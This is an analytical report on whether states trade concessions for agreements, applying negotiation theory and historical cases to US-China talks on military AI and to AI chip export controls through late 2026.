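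These calculations give each state a single set of values. In Musgrave's model, a president can propose a package, but Congress and the foreign government can each veto it. If Congress valued B's limit at only 2, it would try to block a chip sale that meant a loss of 3, even if the president valued the limit at 6. Sebenius also warns that adding issues can bring unintended complexity and more demands for information, and in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, Carraro and Marchiori (2004) note the extra transaction costs. In Washington, the Commerce Department handles chip licences and the Pentagon handles weapons policy, and officials in either could reasonably object to making concessions for the other's agreement.

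### When an offer looks like weakness

So far we have assumed that A and B know each other's values. In practice they have to guess, and they can use each other's offers to do so. The political scientist James Morrow argued in 1992 that a state that offers to link issues may reveal weakness as well as a willingness to compromise. *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2010) explains that in Morrow's model, the two sides bargain over a single issue unless one state, which has private information about how well it would do in a war, offers to add another. The other side then has to consider why it made the offer, since a state that expected to do badly in a war would have a strong reason to offer something extra.

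Extending the invented example shows how this might stop a deal. Suppose B's limit is worth 6 to A if A is confident and 10 if A is worried, and B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A is worried. B can accept the original exchange and gain 3, or hold out for a larger chip package that is worth 12 to B and lowers A's payoff by 7. B would gain 8 from the larger package, but A would agree to it only if worried.

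If B thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A is worried, holding out is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 to B, so B does better to take the original exchange, which is worth 3 to each side. Now suppose that A proposes the exchange, and that a worried A is twice as likely as a confident one to do so. The offer raises B's estimate that A is worried from 30 to about 46 per cent. Holding out is now worth about 3.7, so B asks for more. If A is in fact confident, it refuses, and A's proposal has led both sides to lose a deal that B would otherwise have accepted.

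Trager replies that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling. If negotiators assume any offer to compromise comes from weakness, nobody makes one, so nobody sees evidence that the assumption is wrong. Agreement is easier if each side believes the other does not always read compromise as a sign of weakness.

Trager also shows how a second issue can make a demand more credible. In his model, a state facing a rival over two issues can say that one is worth fighting for and the other is not. By admitting this, the state gives up a chance of winning on both, so the rival has reason to believe it. In his numerical example, the rival at first sees a 60 per cent chance that the state would fight over a given issue, and becomes certain that it would once the state has conceded the other. Trager illustrates this with the 1961 Vienna summit, where President John F. Kennedy told the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev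 that they were "not now talking about Laos" while insisting that he would not give way on Berlin.

Both models concern crises that could lead to war, and talks on military AI are usually calmer. Still, a US government that offered chips in exchange for limits on Chinese autonomous weapons would show Beijing that it feared those weapons more than it valued the chip controls. Beijing might take the offer as a sign of seriousness and accept, or it might conclude that the weapons were worth more than it had thought. Washington could reduce this risk by letting a third country propose the exchange, since Beijing would then learn less about Washington from the proposal.

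### Trade offers in alliance talks

Whether linkage helps states agree is hard to study because archives preserve treaties far better than records of failed negotiations. A scholar who looked only at signed agreements could not tell how often linked offers had failed. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, addressed this by collecting data on failed negotiations over European military alliances and combining them with an existing database of alliance treaties.

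*Issue linkage and international cooperation* (Poast, 2013) reports on 308 negotiations between 1815 and 1945, of which 181 ended in an alliance and 127 did not. Poast found the failures in published diplomatic histories. In one from 1816, Spain wanted British help against rebellions in its colonies, but refused Britain's condition that it open the colonies to trade. States can easily negotiate alliances and trade agreements separately, and usually do, so when one appeared in talks about the other, Poast could be fairly sure the link was deliberate.

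The statistical method, matching, compares negotiations that included a trade offer with similar ones that did not. In the 2013 article, the similarities included:

- the size of the smallest participant's armed forces
- whether the states shared borders
- whether a major crisis was under way or imminent
- whether the same group of states had negotiated before
- whether they were discussing an offensive or defensive alliance

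The difference in how often the matched negotiations succeeded is the estimated effect of the offer.

Poast's doctoral dissertation, also called *Issue Linkage and International Cooperation*, puts this effect at 36 percentage points for 1860 to 1945. Diplomatic historians may not have recorded some trade offers made in failed talks, which would make the offers look more effective than they were. After allowing for this, Poast estimates that the effect was at most 23 points.

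For 1815 to 1859, the estimated effect was a fall of 51 points, though Poast urges great caution because there were so few cases. He explains the difference by arguing that European governments put little value on trade agreements before the Anglo-French treaty of 1860, the first major free trade agreement between European powers. In the invented example, this is the case where B values the chips too little. An offer can also do some harm if the recipient suspects the motives behind it, and many Europeans at the time saw free trade as a British scheme.

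Only 12 of the 308 negotiations included a trade offer (another eight included an offer of aid), and those 12 are spread over both periods, so a few different outcomes could have changed the results considerably. Matching can also account only for recorded differences. If diplomats tended to offer trade when they sensed that an alliance was close, the offers would appear to have caused agreements that were likely anyway.

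Poast suggests that if linkage worked in alliance negotiations, it should work in many others, since few subjects matter more to a state than its survival. The stakes in military AI talks may be comparable, and future allies in the nineteenth century often distrusted each other a good deal. But opening markets to an ally makes the ally richer and therefore more useful in a war, whereas selling chips to a rival, as the United States would be doing with China, makes the rival more dangerous. Poast's results are therefore decent evidence that governments will sometimes trade economic benefits for security promises, but weak evidence that rivals would trade chips for military restraint.

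### Missiles and missile defence, 1985–1987

A deal that both sides want can fail because one of them has tied it to another issue. In March 1985 the United States and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva on long-range nuclear weapons, intermediate-range missiles, and space and missile defence. Soviet leaders were most worried about the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's programme to develop a shield against missiles, and wanted limits on it in return for cuts in missiles.

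Early in 1986 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, indicated that an agreement on intermediate-range missiles could go ahead separately. By the Reykjavik summit in October he had put these missiles back into the package. There he and Reagan largely agreed to remove them from Europe and limit each side to 100 warheads on them elsewhere. Gorbachev would accept this only with a commitment to confine missile defence research to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without agreement on any of the three subjects.

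On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev separated the intermediate-range missiles from the other issues in the package. He and Reagan signed the INF Treaty that December, although the United States had not given up its missile defence programme. Linking the issues had plainly been an obstacle to agreement, but it was not the only one. The negotiators still had to settle the inspections described earlier, and Moscow also agreed to give up the missiles it had planned to keep in Asia.

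To illustrate with invented numbers, if the missile deal was worth 3 to each side and limits on missile defence would have set Washington back 5, the package would have left Washington 2 worse off than no deal. Moscow could hold out for the package or accept the missile deal alone. Holding out made sense while it thought that Reagan might give way or that the shield might work. By 1987 Soviet scientists had been telling Gorbachev that cheap countermeasures could defeat the shield, which made the concession he was demanding less valuable and the delay harder to justify. *To Link or Not to Link?* (McKibben 2016) similarly relates states' decisions to add or drop issues to the effects of success and the losses from failure.

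An agreement on military AI could face the same difficulty. A ban on AI-initiated attacks on nuclear command systems, for example, would be a modest rule that is useful to both sides. If Beijing accepted it only on the condition that chip controls were repealed, it might get neither the ban nor the repeal.

### Sanctions on a defence minister, 2023

In 2018 the United States sanctioned Li Shangfu, a Chinese general, over his department's purchases of Russian fighter jets and air defence missiles. Li became China's defence minister in March 2023. When the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to meet him at a security conference in Singapore that June, China declined, and Chinese officials pointed to the sanctions. The two men shook hands at dinner but held no formal talks.

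Lifting the sanctions was a precondition, since Washington would have gained only a conversation with Li in return. American officials replied that the sanctions did not prevent Li from meeting Austin. President Joe Biden said in May that lifting them was under negotiation, but the State Department soon said it had no plans to do so.

The sanctions were probably only part of the explanation. China had cut off several military channels in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 it refused a call from Austin after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, although the Chinese defence minister at the time was not under American sanctions. Beijing may have wanted to withhold talks anyway and used the sanctions on Li as a reason that was easy to explain.

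Washington never had to decide whether a meeting was worth the concession. China removed Li from office in October 2023, and Biden and Xi agreed the next month to restore military contacts. Austin spoke to Li's successor, Dong Jun, in April 2024. Both the minister and the political climate had changed by the time contacts resumed, so it is unclear which had mattered more.

### Arms control talks and Taiwan, 2024

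On 17 July 2024, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesperson, Lin Jian, criticised American arms sales to Taiwan and said that China had "consequently" decided to hold off on a new round of arms control talks with the United States. The two governments had met the previous November for their first nuclear arms control talks in five years, according to an editorial from VOA, the US government's broadcaster. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024) reports that Lin also said China was ready to keep communicating if the United States respected its "core interests".

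Liang lists four arms packages for Taiwan that Washington had announced since the November meeting. They covered military electronics, F-16 parts, drones and loitering munitions, and were worth a little over $1 billion in total, though approval does not always lead to a contract or a delivery. Congress had also provided $2 billion in military financing.

The Biden administration rejected the connection. DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) describes the administration's policy of "compartmentalization" as keeping nuclear non-proliferation separate from other disputes with China. A State Department spokesperson accused Beijing of following Russia's lead. Russia had cited US support for Ukraine when it suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

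Lin's statement is good evidence that China publicly made arms control talks depend on another issue, but weaker evidence that the talks would have continued without the arms sales. AFP's *China says halted nuclear arms talks with US over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024) reports that the talks had already stalled by January, when a White House official was urging Beijing to respond to American ideas on reducing risks.

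Kulacki (2024), in *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, notes that Lin mentioned other American behaviour without specifying it, and points to tariffs, restrictions on technology and increased US military activity near China. He also describes two disappointing meetings. At the official meeting in November, American participants wanted more openness about China's nuclear forces, while the Chinese side apparently saw no sign that Washington would abandon "strategic competition". A long-standing Chinese participant left an unofficial meeting in Shanghai four months later having "lost heart".

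Others thought Beijing had little interest in the talks to begin with. Defense Priorities (2024), an American think tank, judged that they were unlikely to produce anything substantial and that China was reluctant to negotiate. In a report by the state-run Global Times, *US 'shifts blame' after damaging political atmosphere for arms control talks* (2024), Chinese analysts said that American efforts still centred on containing China. If Beijing expected the talks mainly to expose its nuclear build-up, it lost little by suspending them and could protest against the arms sales at the same time.

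Four months after the suspension, Biden and Xi still agreed on their statement about human control of nuclear launch, although the United States had not stopped selling arms to Taiwan. Beijing evidently did not demand a concession on Taiwan before joining a statement that required so little of it, which suggests that it reserves such demands for talks that could require more.

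## What states have agreed on military AI and what was given in return

American and Chinese officials discussed AI repeatedly between May 2024 and November 2026. According to the US government, the two countries' presidents twice agreed in that period to keep humans involved in military decisions. Neither government has publicly named a concession it made in return.

| Step | What it produced on AI | Form | Means of checking | What each side visibly sought or received |
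|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange of views | Official talks | None | China protested against US restrictions |
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Affirmation by both presidents | None | Each received the same promise from the other |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A plan for a dialogue | Statements by officials | None | New trade bodies, with no known link to AI |
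| Chinese state-linked account, August 2026 | Conditions for talks | Social media post | None | China sought proof that US firms face the same rules |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Closely matching official texts | None | Tariff cuts in both directions, Chinese coal purchases |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's account in an interview | None | No visible concession; the US had just tightened chip controls |

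Only Lima and Shenzhen produced anything like a military AI commitment. The other steps are mainly evidence of what each side wanted and whether it tried to get something in return.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The US and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the meeting focused on military applications but suffered from mismatched delegations. Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade. The Chinese side also protested against American restrictions on its AI industry.

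China protested the restrictions, but there is no public sign that it offered to limit its military AI if Washington lifted them. MacCarthy and Schonander treat the mismatch between the two sides as a staffing problem. It may also have arisen because the Americans saw AI risk as a technical matter while the Chinese saw it as inseparable from the restrictions, in which case more engineers would not have helped much.

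Six months later President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting, so this is the best-documented promise in the record. It is very narrow, because it does not cover the AI systems that inform a launch decision. The two presidents also created no means of checking whether it is kept.

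Each side appears to have received only the other's identical promise. China got no concession on Taiwan, even though it had suspended arms control talks in July. It got no relief on chips either, since Washington tightened its controls again on 2 December, about two weeks after the meeting. Biden had only two months left in office, so he was poorly placed to offer any concession that would take time to deliver.

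### The Beijing summit, May 2026

The next step came eighteen months later, when Trump visited Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. Neither statement limits what either country's military may do. Both governments would presumably like to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals anyway, so neither had much reason to demand anything in return.

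The summit also produced a Board of Trade, which appears to deal with "non-sensitive goods" such as farm products, energy and consumer goods. According to the Council on Foreign Relations analysis *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, this leaves out advanced chips, AI, military technology, Taiwan and export controls. Trading chips for military restraint would therefore have fallen outside the board's scope, because both sides of the exchange are excluded.

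The two governments had separately been making technology concessions to each other. One contributor to DigiChina's forum on the summit describes about six months of mutual de-escalation, in which the United States eased controls on some AI chips and on mid-range chips and equipment, and China suspended controls on rare earths. This looks much more like an exchange than anything the two sides have done on military AI, because each relaxed a restriction that was hurting the other and could count what it received.

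American specialists disagreed about what Washington should seek from the AI dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander describe several positions:

- Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted agreements that would place some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities.
- Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thought the two governments could define red lines on subjects including autonomous military escalation.
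- Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment favoured "parallel" action, in which neither side makes its own precautions depend on the other's.

MacCarthy and Schonander side with Sheehan. They want technical experts to share methods of testing models and reducing risks, and they would leave red lines until the two sides have built some trust. They reject letting China have more powerful chips in return for limits on its open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. McGuire wants a more ambitious dialogue and advocates mutual constraints, but would also keep export controls out of it rather than offer chips in exchange.

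That spring, China could also ask for something new, access to an advanced American AI model. On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model publicly. It gave access to selected organisations, none of them Chinese, so that they could strengthen their defences. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. Access to such a model could help China protect its own networks, but Triolo called the idea "politically radioactive" in the United States, and MacCarthy and Schonander would also keep it off the agenda. Offering model access would have the same main weakness as offering chips, because a model that finds vulnerabilities for defenders can also find them for attackers.

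### China's conditions for talks, August 2026

On 30 August the Chinese state-linked account Yuyuantantian said that before any "substantive" talks on AI, Washington had to prove that American AI companies faced the same rules. It also said that all participants should together draw a clear line between genuine security threats and "mere technological competition".

The second demand could matter more for chip controls than the first. Washington justifies the controls on security grounds, so if the two governments had to agree on what counts as a security threat, Beijing could argue that some of the controls were really about competition. This is an inference, but it fits the protest in Geneva two years earlier.

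Officials often use the account to signal their thinking, according to Deccan Chronicle. A demand made this way is easy to drop because no minister has to withdraw it. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI about three weeks later, though there was no public sign that Washington had supplied the proof. Beijing may have dropped the condition or not considered these first talks substantive, or Washington may have privately given assurances about its companies. The condition did not prevent the talks, and the two governments soon agreed to continue them.

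### The Washington summit, September 2026

Lonergan recounts that US officials proposed an incident channel when Bessent met He in New York shortly before Xi's state visit. Bessent described the aim as moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. Because the US made the request, China was in a position to ask for something in return.

The setting would have made a bargain easy to arrange. A spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry said that the first AI dialogue took place within the eighth round of economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The same round covered tariff cuts, new trade and investment councils and an extension of the trade truce. A report by the state broadcaster CCTV News, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, named He and Bessent as the leads for the AI dialogue. The same two officials therefore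 handled both AI and trade in one set of meetings, and could have exchanged a concession on one for a concession on the other without writing it down.

The published results give little support to this idea. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reproduces China's official list, which ranges from a shared position on Iranian nuclear weapons to two giant pandas for Atlanta. The seventh item establishes a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The fifth covers the trade truce and a $30 billion reciprocal tariff reduction. The list does not make any item conditional on another.

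The visible concessions also include nothing extra for China in return for accepting the AI channel. According to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026), the tariff arrangement covers $30 billion of goods in each direction, so each side's cuts are matched by the other's. The truce extension benefits both sides. China also made a concession of its own by agreeing to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028.

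China may have received recognition in return. The first item on its list commits the two countries to a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability" based on respect, fairness and reciprocity, a phrase Xi praised again in Shenzhen. It requires little of Washington, particularly since the two governments define strategic stability differently, as CFR points out. But there is no evidence that either side offered the phrase in exchange for the AI channel, and it may just have been the heading for everything else they presented.

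*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese official texts, which are almost identical on AI. The American version uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and gives the date of the next exchange as "by November 2026", while the Chinese version has "in November 2026". The similarity suggests that officials negotiated these sentences word by word.

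They negotiated a modest arrangement. As of mid-November, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, but the Chinese list does not connect it to AI. Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, which suggests he was not offering to limit American AI in exchange for Chinese limits.

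### The Shenzhen understanding, November 2026

Bessent set out Washington's aims for the Shenzhen meeting in a speech on 10 November, nine days before the leaders met. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said the meeting would advance the new dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The last aim was general, and the reported passage does not mention military decisions.

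Trump and Xi met on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department tightened chip controls. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The White House does not appear to have published a text of the agreement, so the American account depends on this interview.

AsiaOne's account shows that the wording in the interview shifts. Xi's remark is different again in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

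| Speaker | Wording | What it would cover if read literally |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent | "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" | Every military decision made by AI, however small |
| Bessent | AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Major actions only, perhaps including how forces carry them out |
| Bessent | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | The start of a major operation |
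| Xi | The two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | All AI, with no specific military decision named |

Suppose a general orders an air campaign and an AI system then picks each target without further approval. Using this system would break the promise under Bessent's first wording, because a person has to be involved in every decision. Under the third wording, it would not, because a person launched the campaign. The second could be read either way, depending on whether a single strike counts as a major action. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since an officer who watches the system work but has no time to stop it might count as involved.

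Bessent again referred to the narrower category of major operations when he summed up the agreement, so that is the safer reading of what US officials believe they obtained.

Beijing does not appear to have confirmed any of Bessent's versions. The English account attributes the sentence on human control to Xi alone, and places it after a call for better coordination against AI safety risks. The longer Chinese report, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), includes the same sentence. It also says Trump called for more cooperation on agricultural products, energy and "super intelligence", but does not mention military decisions. It does record a joint agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so the reporters distinguished what Xi said from what both sides accepted.

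Bessent may still be right despite the omission. After the Beijing summit in May, the White House listed rare earths among the results, while China's main diplomatic account did not name them, even though China had suspended its controls. Beijing may omit a point because it considers it minor or does not want to appear to have conceded it. But the September texts show that the two governments can publish matching sentences when they want to. They did not do so this time, and Beijing could easily say later that it had only endorsed human control of AI in general.

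China's silence could also help it bargain. If China has not publicly made the promise Bessent described, it can still ask for something in return for confirming it, defining it or putting it in writing. There is no evidence that China intends to do this.

In Shenzhen, neither government announced a clear concession in return. Bessent called the trade discussion "robust" without giving specifics, and American officials had said beforehand that no agreement on the tariff cuts would be ready. Bessent also said that the proper chip restrictions were in place. Xi asked Washington to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump said that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. There is little sign that Trump's statement was a concession for AI commitments, since American presidents had taken this position for years and neither account connects it to AI.

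It was unclear in early December whether the separate November round of the dialogue had taken place. EconoTimes described it as still due on 17 November. On 23 November the Brookings Institution held an online discussion, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), on how the two countries were proceeding with the dialogue and the incident channel. The leaders' conversation may have served as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. But there is no public record of experts meeting to discuss testing, or of either side using the channel.

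### Were the promises paid for?

MacCarthy and Schonander make the clearest argument that neither government gave anything in return for the other's commitment in the Lima statement. They say each thought it sensible, for its own reasons, to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and neither's decision depended on the other accepting the same constraint. The two governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement.

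If this is right, the two governments made parallel promises in Lima rather than an exchange. They could still bargain over timing, since either could agree to a joint announcement early or make the other wait, but a concession on timing is worth far less than a concession on policy. MacCarthy and Schonander have a stake in this reading because they want future talks to follow the same pattern. But their account fits the sequence of events, including the lack of any American concession on Taiwan or chips.

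Governments sometimes hide what they gave in return for an agreement, so an official readout can leave out part of the deal. In 1962 the Kennedy administration privately assured Moscow that it would remove American missiles from Turkey as part of the settlement of the Cuban missile crisis, and it kept the assurance secret for years.

A lack of evidence for a hidden payment counts for more when such a secret would probably have leaked by now. In an example with invented numbers, an observer starts with a 20 per cent suspicion that each promise involved a hidden payment. For Lima, two years have passed and the American administration has changed, so perhaps half of all such secrets would have leaked. The lack of a leak lowers the suspicion to about 11 per cent. Shenzhen is only two weeks old. If nine in ten such secrets would last that long, the suspicion falls only to about 18 per cent.

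Chips are the least likely hidden concession in 2026. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer twice said that they were outside the September talks, and Washington further restricted access to them in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent also said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", but pressure in Washington for tighter limits would have given him reason to say so even if there had been a trade. The new chip rule is better evidence than his denial, because it hurt Chinese companies just before their president met Trump. A hidden concession on another subject, such as the timing of an arms sale or a blacklist decision, would be harder to rule out.

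Goodwill around the trade truce may have made it easier to promise human control, without either side making the truce or the promise conditional on the other. Both governments wanted calm relations in the autumn of 2026, and such a statement would have helped to show that the relationship was working. This explanation fits September well, when officials discussed AI inside the trade consultations and announced the results together.

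Goodwill is a poor explanation for the agreement in Lima. There was no comparable trade truce in November 2024, and relations were about to get worse. The chip rule of 16 November is also evidence against it, though the two leaders may have decided not to let one dispute spoil the meeting.

Events over the next few weeks could help show how much goodwill over trade matters to the AI dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they may settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. Goodwill would look less important if the dialogue continued after the truce broke down, and more important if both stopped together, though even that would not show that one had been given in exchange for the other.

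The simplest explanation for Lima is that promising human control of nuclear launch required so little sacrifice that neither side needed a concession in return. It is the commitment a rival has least reason to offer anything for, and Washington had already made it on its own.

Shenzhen is harder to judge because the promise is unclear. A rule that a person must launch any major operation would probably constrain both armed forces very little, since generals and political leaders want to make that decision themselves. Requiring a person to take part in every military decision made by AI would constrain them far more. It could rule out automatic missile defences, and it would restrict autonomous drones that had lost contact with their operators. If Beijing had accepted this stricter rule and received nothing in return, that would be strong evidence that states give away valuable commitments.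 Beijing is unlikely to have done so, because there is no agreed text.

The promise could have been both easy to make and a sign of goodwill. If it required little of either government, that would explain why neither demanded much in return, and goodwill would help explain why they announced it when they did. Together, these explanations fit the public record better than a hidden exchange does, though the case is stronger for Lima than for Shenzhen. The record can't show what a more demanding military AI commitment could be traded for, because neither government has yet publicly accepted one that would clearly require it to give something up.

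### Agreements among larger groups

At the February 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a non-binding declaration of principles, including human responsibility over AI-enabled weapons and clear chains of command. The United States and China did not endorse it. The declaration included no concessions on chips, sanctions or trade in return for endorsement.

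In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The United States voted against it, a year after Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The change of administration may partly explain the difference. The resolution also covered much more than the launch decision, including warning and communications systems, where armed forces would give up more by accepting limits.

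States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. These talks work by consensus, so in principle a single government could withhold its agreement until it got something on another subject. A government that only wants to keep its weapons can also block agreement without asking for anything in return, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which of the two a government is doing.

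## Access to AI chips as payment

Since the summer of 2025, the United States has exchanged access to AI chips for a share of the sales revenue, for supplies of rare earths, and for investment and security assurances from Gulf states. There is no public record of it exchanging chips for a promise about military AI. The closest equivalent is the military end-use pledge that comes with each licence. Even if a buyer kept this pledge, China's armed forces could still use AI as they liked on other hardware.

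### What chips have bought so far

In April 2025 Washington blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. By late May it had also restricted chip design software and aircraft parts. In trade talks, it then eased the controls on software and parts, and in July signalled that it would license the H20 after all (Gordon 2025, *U.S.-China chip war*). American officials argued that they needed such agreements to get China to loosen its own controls on rare earth magnets, which threatened American carmakers and defence firms.

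The United States and China have included chip access in a bargain at least once. Washington gave up little, since it was mostly lifting restrictions that were a few months old. China's licensing of rare earths was equally recent. Each side could also count what it received.

In August 2025 President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling certain chips in China. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher, told Gordon that this was an add-on to licences that Washington had already offered as part of the trade truce. The revenue share was not linkage between states, because the companies were paying and China had promised nothing extra. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it a "beta test" for other industries.

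On 8 December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China in return for a 25 per cent share of the sales. The H200 is nearly six times as powerful as the H20, according to *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a brief from FDD, a Washington institute that opposed the decision. The government collects its share as a tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they pass through the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the chips take this route.

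Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. If the tariff applied to roughly that value, Washington collected about $600 million. The federal government takes in more than $5 trillion a year, so revenue alone is unlikely to explain the policy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave another reason in 2025, saying he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

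The clearest exchange of export restrictions came in November 2025. The month before, China had greatly expanded its rare earth controls and added controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, China paused the new measures for a year, and Washington paused its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies. On 9 November 2026 both governments extended their pauses to 10 January 2027 (Business Standard, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026; Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Because the pauses end on the same date, neither side has to trust the other for long, and each can bring its restriction back if the other does.

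The pause left in place the licensing system that China had introduced in April 2025, which may be one reason supplies have disappointed Washington. China was buying the 25 million tons of soybeans it had promised but was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

The chip rule of 16 November 2026 strained the truce. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). An easy one would have been to let its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States end on 27 November, as scheduled. Instead, it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, as Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026)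 reports. Either Beijing did not regard chip access as part of the truce, or it thought it would get more by waiting for the leaders' meeting in Miami in December. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, favours something like the second explanation. She thinks Beijing blames the new curbs on divisions within the administration and sees Trump as its "best option".

The Gulf deals come closer to trading chips for security promises. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and in 2024 it received a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft under assurances to the American and Emirati governments. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed to align its national security rules with those of the United States and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as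 powerful as those it was building at home. That November, Saudi Arabia raised its investment pledge to almost $1 trillion. In the same week the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

These deals show that a government will change its security policy to get chips. But the Emirates are an American partner that hosts American cloud companies, and they mainly gave up business with a third country. Outsiders can observe that fairly well by checking whether buildings contain Huawei equipment. China, by contrast, would be limiting its own armed forces for the benefit of the country it regards as their main opponent.

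| What Washington gave | What it received | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| H20 licences, summer 2025 | Easier supply of rare earth magnets, plus a promised 15 per cent of revenue | The January 2026 licensing rule also covers weaker chips such as the H20 |
| H200 licences, December 2025 | 25 per cent, collected as a tariff | Licensing policy apparently in force, but Nvidia had stopped shipping |
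| Pause of the affiliates rule, November 2025 | Pause of China's October 2025 controls on rare earths, diamonds and battery technology | Both paused until 10 January 2027 |
| Other parts of the trade truce | Pause of China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports | Paused until 27 January 2027 |
| Other parts of the trade truce | Chinese purchases of soybeans and other farm goods | In September, on track for soybeans and behind on the rest |
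| Chips for the Gulf, 2025 | Investment and security assurances | Licences still needed; much of the promised investment still to come |

The Gulf entry reflects the November 2026 rule, which restored earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries, as Morrison Foerster explains. One of those groups has long included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

### What the end-use pledge requires

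The exporter, usually Nvidia or AMD, makes the pledge under the January 2026 rule, but much of the information behind it comes from the Chinese buyer. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, an application has to include:

- the buyer's procedures for screening its own customers, so that military users cannot reach the chips over the internet
- a description of physical security at the site
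- a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places
- where the buyer rents out computing power, confirmation that it will not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without the Bureau's permission

The exporter also has to show that the sale will not delay orders from American customers.

The Bureau is responsible for checking on the chips once they have left the United States. Its officers have visited Chinese companies for years, but China's Commerce Ministry has to arrange the visits, so the officers cannot arrive unannounced. If a company's government keeps blocking a check, the Bureau's policy since 2022 has been to put the company on a watch list, and eventually on the Entity List.

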